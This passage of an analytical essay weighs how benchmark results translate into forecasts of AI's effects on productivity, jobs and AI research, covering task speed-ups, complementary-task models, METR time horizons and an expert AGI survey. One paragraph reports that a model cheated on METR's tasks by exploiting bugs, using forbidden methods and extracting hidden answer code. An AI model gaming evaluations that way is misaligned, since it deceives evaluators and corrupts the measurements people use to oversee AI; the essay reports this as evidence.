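- *The model is still quick.* OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a computer-use benchmark. If the professional has to sit and wait that long, the speed-up falls to 1.6. If the professional can do something else, the wait hardly matters.
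- *Review takes as long as grading did.* The 109 minutes come from graders comparing deliverables for a study. A manager who trusts the model might take ten minutes, and a lawyer who is liable for the result might take longer than the graders.
- *Review catches every serious mistake.* The formula has no term for the cost of the ones it misses. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic mistakes can be disproportionately expensive.
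- *Wins are unrelated to task length.* The published speed-up multiplies an average failure rate by an average duration, but models won less often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 60 minutes and half take 748, which still averages 404, and the model wins 90% of the short ones and 58% of the long ones. Its average win rate is 74%, but the speed-up is only 1.48.

The formula is also partly pessimistic because it includes time for the professional to start from scratch after every failure, although experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as usable. The input for human time is uncertain too. The formula uses 404 minutes, but elsewhere the same paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the 220 tasks, and with that figure GPT-5's speed-up would have been 1.24. I'd treat "somewhat under two times" as a fair estimate for a model at 74%, on self-contained tasks like GDPval's.

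### When tasks depend on one another

To get from tasks to the economy, the simplest method is to add up the savings. Daron Acemoglu does this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025):

productivity gain = share of costs in the affected tasks × average saving on those tasks

If AI affects about 4.6% of the economy's tasks over ten years and cuts their costs by an average of 14.4%, the gain is about 0.66% for the whole decade. These inputs come from studies of early language models and could be far too low now. A forecaster who thinks AI will affect 30% of costs and save 30% on them gets 9% from the same formula. Tamkin and McCrory's much higher estimate of 1.8% a year also adds up savings task by task.

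Adding up the savings from each task works well when a saving on one task has the same value whatever happens to the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study the case where the qualities of the tasks multiply instead. The name refers to the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a consultant's report requires data collection, analysis and a presentation, each a third of the work, and the client pays only if all three are right. Two agents with the same average score across these tasks can differ in how often they produce a report the client will pay for.

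| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the three tasks | 80%, 80%, 80% | 100%, 100%, 40% |
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Reports fully right, agent alone | 51% | 40% |
| Reports fully right, with a person who never errs presenting | 64% | 100% |

The third row is the product of the scores, assuming that failures are independent. Agent A is better at working alone, but agent B is far more useful to a firm that keeps a person to do the presentation. A forecaster who has only the 80% average can't tell which situation the firm is in.

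Workers also get better at the tasks they keep. Gans and Goldfarb assume that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken. Suppose the consultant does each of the three tasks at a quality of 0.8, which gives a total quality of 0.8³ = 0.51. If a machine collects the data, the consultant has more time for the other two tasks and raises the quality of each to 0.9. The total is then 0.81 times the machine's quality, so the firm gains only if the machine's quality is above 0.63. As the machine improves from 0.4 to 0.6, the firm keeps the task with the consultant, but at 0.65 it hands over the whole task. Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may need to automate several tasks together before any of them is worth automating.

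Their model also allows workers' income to rise under partial automation, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks linearly, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

The two approaches sometimes give the same result. If agent B costs almost nothing and the consultant still presents, the labour cost of a report falls by two thirds under both. Output per consultant can then triple, but further improvements in data collection or analysis won't raise it any more. The results differ when mistakes spread from one task to another, or when the human task can't expand. For example, if only one partner may sign off reports and is already fully booked, the firm can't produce more reports.

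I'd add up small savings on separate tasks, like the clerk's letters, and use the bottleneck model for work that has to be right as a whole. Most forecasts of large-scale automation are about the second kind of work. Benchmarks could help by reporting which tasks in a project failed and whether a person could have stepped in at that point.

### Adoption and the reshaping of jobs

Employers care whether work is good enough to use, which benchmark scores show only indirectly. In Hong and colleagues' test of Epoch AI's own work, even the leading agents produced nothing acceptable without changes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which includes newer models, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. Yet Epoch has already partly automated the production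 of its basic charts. Adoption may therefore lag behind scores for a long time and then happen quickly, one task at a time.

Agents' progress also varies by industry. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Orchestration Gap* that agents have advanced quickly on digital tasks but have barely touched logistics, healthcare operations and construction, where coordinated automation could matter most. For example, a hospital's agent might write perfect discharge letters while patients still wait for a porter, a pharmacist and a free bed.

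The effect on employment then depends on how customers respond. Suppose AI cuts the time to prepare a set of accounts from ten hours to five. If clients order as many as before, the accountants' hours fall by half. If the lower price doubles the orders, hours stay the same, and if it triples them, hours rise by 50%. A forecaster can't tell from a benchmark which of these will happen, however representative it is. The jobs also change, since accountants with spare time may take on advisory work that wasn't on the original task list.

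### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters instead use the length of the tasks an AI can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure, and METR, where Kwa and colleagues work, has kept it up to date.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs each agent six times per task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. In simplified notation:

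chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / *h*)^*k*)

The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, so *h* is its "50% time horizon". The number *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

| Model | METR's measurement | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
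|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, later corrected | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or over 270 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

The figures for Opus 4.6 are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

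The difference between the last two columns matters a lot for automation. Opus 4.6's horizon is ten times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Putting both figures into the formula gives a *k* of about 0.6, and the curve then predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR warns that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require many more tasks, so the 20-second figure only illustrates how quickly the usable task length shrinks when an employer can't tolerate mistakes.

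GPT-5.6 Sol's entry is strange because the model cheated. METR found that it exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, counting these attempts as failures gives a score of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. An employer should use the lower figure. The cheating itself is also important evidence for forecasting risk.

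Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise even when models don't cheat. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the version of its test released in January 2026. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

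Doublings of a time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty, though, and forecasters who count them on a chart will miss this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

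Cautious forecasts have also done badly. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at about that 80th percentile.

### Task length is not time share

A horizon describes the length of one task instance, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish from the share of a worker's time that a task takes up. The clerk's longest task, the cash report, takes four hours and fills 10% of the week. Letters take 12 minutes each and also fill 10%. If horizons measured on the clerk's kind of work rose from eight hours to 80, the increase would help only by making the agent more reliable on the clerk's tasks, because none of them takes more than four hours.

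Call centres are a more extreme case, because an employee might spend a whole year on six-minute calls. METR explicitly treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. To turn a time horizon into a share of work, a forecaster would need to know how an occupation's hours are distributed across task instances of different lengths. O*NET doesn't record this distribution.

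Task selection is a bigger obstacle. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by software. The people who set the human times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

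Even a large gap in agents' time horizons need not mean a long delay. Suppose agents' horizon in some occupation is 33 times shorter than in METR's software tasks, a gap of about five doublings. If horizons there also double every 3.6 months, the occupation is only 18 months behind. If they double once a year, it is five years behind, and the delay grows each year. The delay therefore depends mostly on whether horizons in the occupation grow as fast as in software. Horizon lengths differ between fields, but METR has found similar exponential trends in several others, which supports the shorter delay.

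Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, METR-style estimates of the same models' time horizons were 33 times longer than their horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. Naam's comparison uses horizons converted from a general capability index, not METR's own measurements, and the growth data cover only four months. METR's own warnings already give reason to expect a gap in levels, but slower growth on real work would matter much more. Until there are longer records from real workplaces, I wouldn't extend METR's doubling time to nursing, management or the clerk's discrepancies.

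### Sampling the work that matters for risk

Employment weights are wrong for forecasting the most serious risks from AI. One worry is that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can keep it safe, and very few people work on AI development. If 15,000 Americans did frontier AI research, they would hold about 0.01% of the country's 155.5 million jobs. If an agent went from failing at all of their work to doing all of it, an employment-weighted score would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. The evaluator therefore has to sample and report this work separately, as with the clerk's bank checks.

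An employer needs an agent that is right nearly every time, but in research an agent may need to succeed only once if its results are easy to verify. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. A low average score on hard research tasks is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

Evaluators have sampled AI research in several ways. METR's time-horizon tests include automatically marked machine-learning tasks, and GDPx has a category for AI systems that improve AI. These tests are repeatable but favour work with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the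 update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Two judgement tasks are a tiny sample, and staff may be especially critical of work in their own speciality. But the tasks test judgement, which could become the bottleneck. If AI made 90% of a researcher's work instantaneous, but the other 10% was choosing what to study and took as long as before, research could go at most ten times as fast.

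Another approach is to measure the pace of progress directly, without using tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company, concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

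Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, reasons in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as better methods. If better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply the researchers' labour by the square of two to three, or about four to nine.
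3. The easy discoveries go first, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. The second step also depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half of the process. If it counted for two thirds, the range would be about three to five, and if it counted for one third, eight to 27. The same reasoning in reverse is grounds for caution about benchmarks, since an agent that multiplied research labour by ten might only double the rate of progress.

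I think direct measures of the pace of research deserve more weight than task scores in this kind of forecast, because they already reflect the bottlenecks. But they show an acceleration only after it has begun, and they can't show what will limit it next. Task samples can help identify that limit if they include the judgement-heavy parts of research and the companies let outsiders see the results.

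### What would settle a forecast

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence, using a definition unusually close to a benchmark specification. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

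The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. On the same assumption, the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The answers date from April and May, before the strongest current models. The panel also expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. That is a reason to move the forecast dates earlier, but not by much on its own, because a time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about other occupations.

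This question is about every occupation, and an average score can't show that a system meets the standard in all of them. A system that met it in 399 occupations out of 400 would still fall short, whether the exception employed 1.6 million people or 2,000. Weighting by employment or pay doesn't help, and neither does a strong overall result on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and compares models with experts whose percentile nobody knows. The evaluator would need top-decile workers for comparison and tasks from each occupation, including the phone calls and confidential files that most benchmarks leave out.

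A full test covering 400 occupations, with 20 O*NET tasks in each and 30 comparisons per task, would require graders to make 240,000 comparisons. At an hour each, as in GDPval, that is about 120 years of full-time work. In practice, the panel would have to judge from partial evidence, which the forecast's wording allows because the outcome depends on whether most panellists agree.

Showing that AI has not reached the standard takes much less work. One occupation is enough, provided that the system falls short on more than a tenth of its tasks. Epoch's results for research staff already suggest that AI has not reached the standard, because a model that can't do what is expected of an ordinary employee can't beat the top tenth of the profession either.

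Even if the answer were clearly yes, the effect on employment would still be uncertain. If a clerk costs $25 an hour, the definition allows an AI to cost up to $125 for the same amount of work, and no wholesaler would pay that much to have its discrepancies traced.
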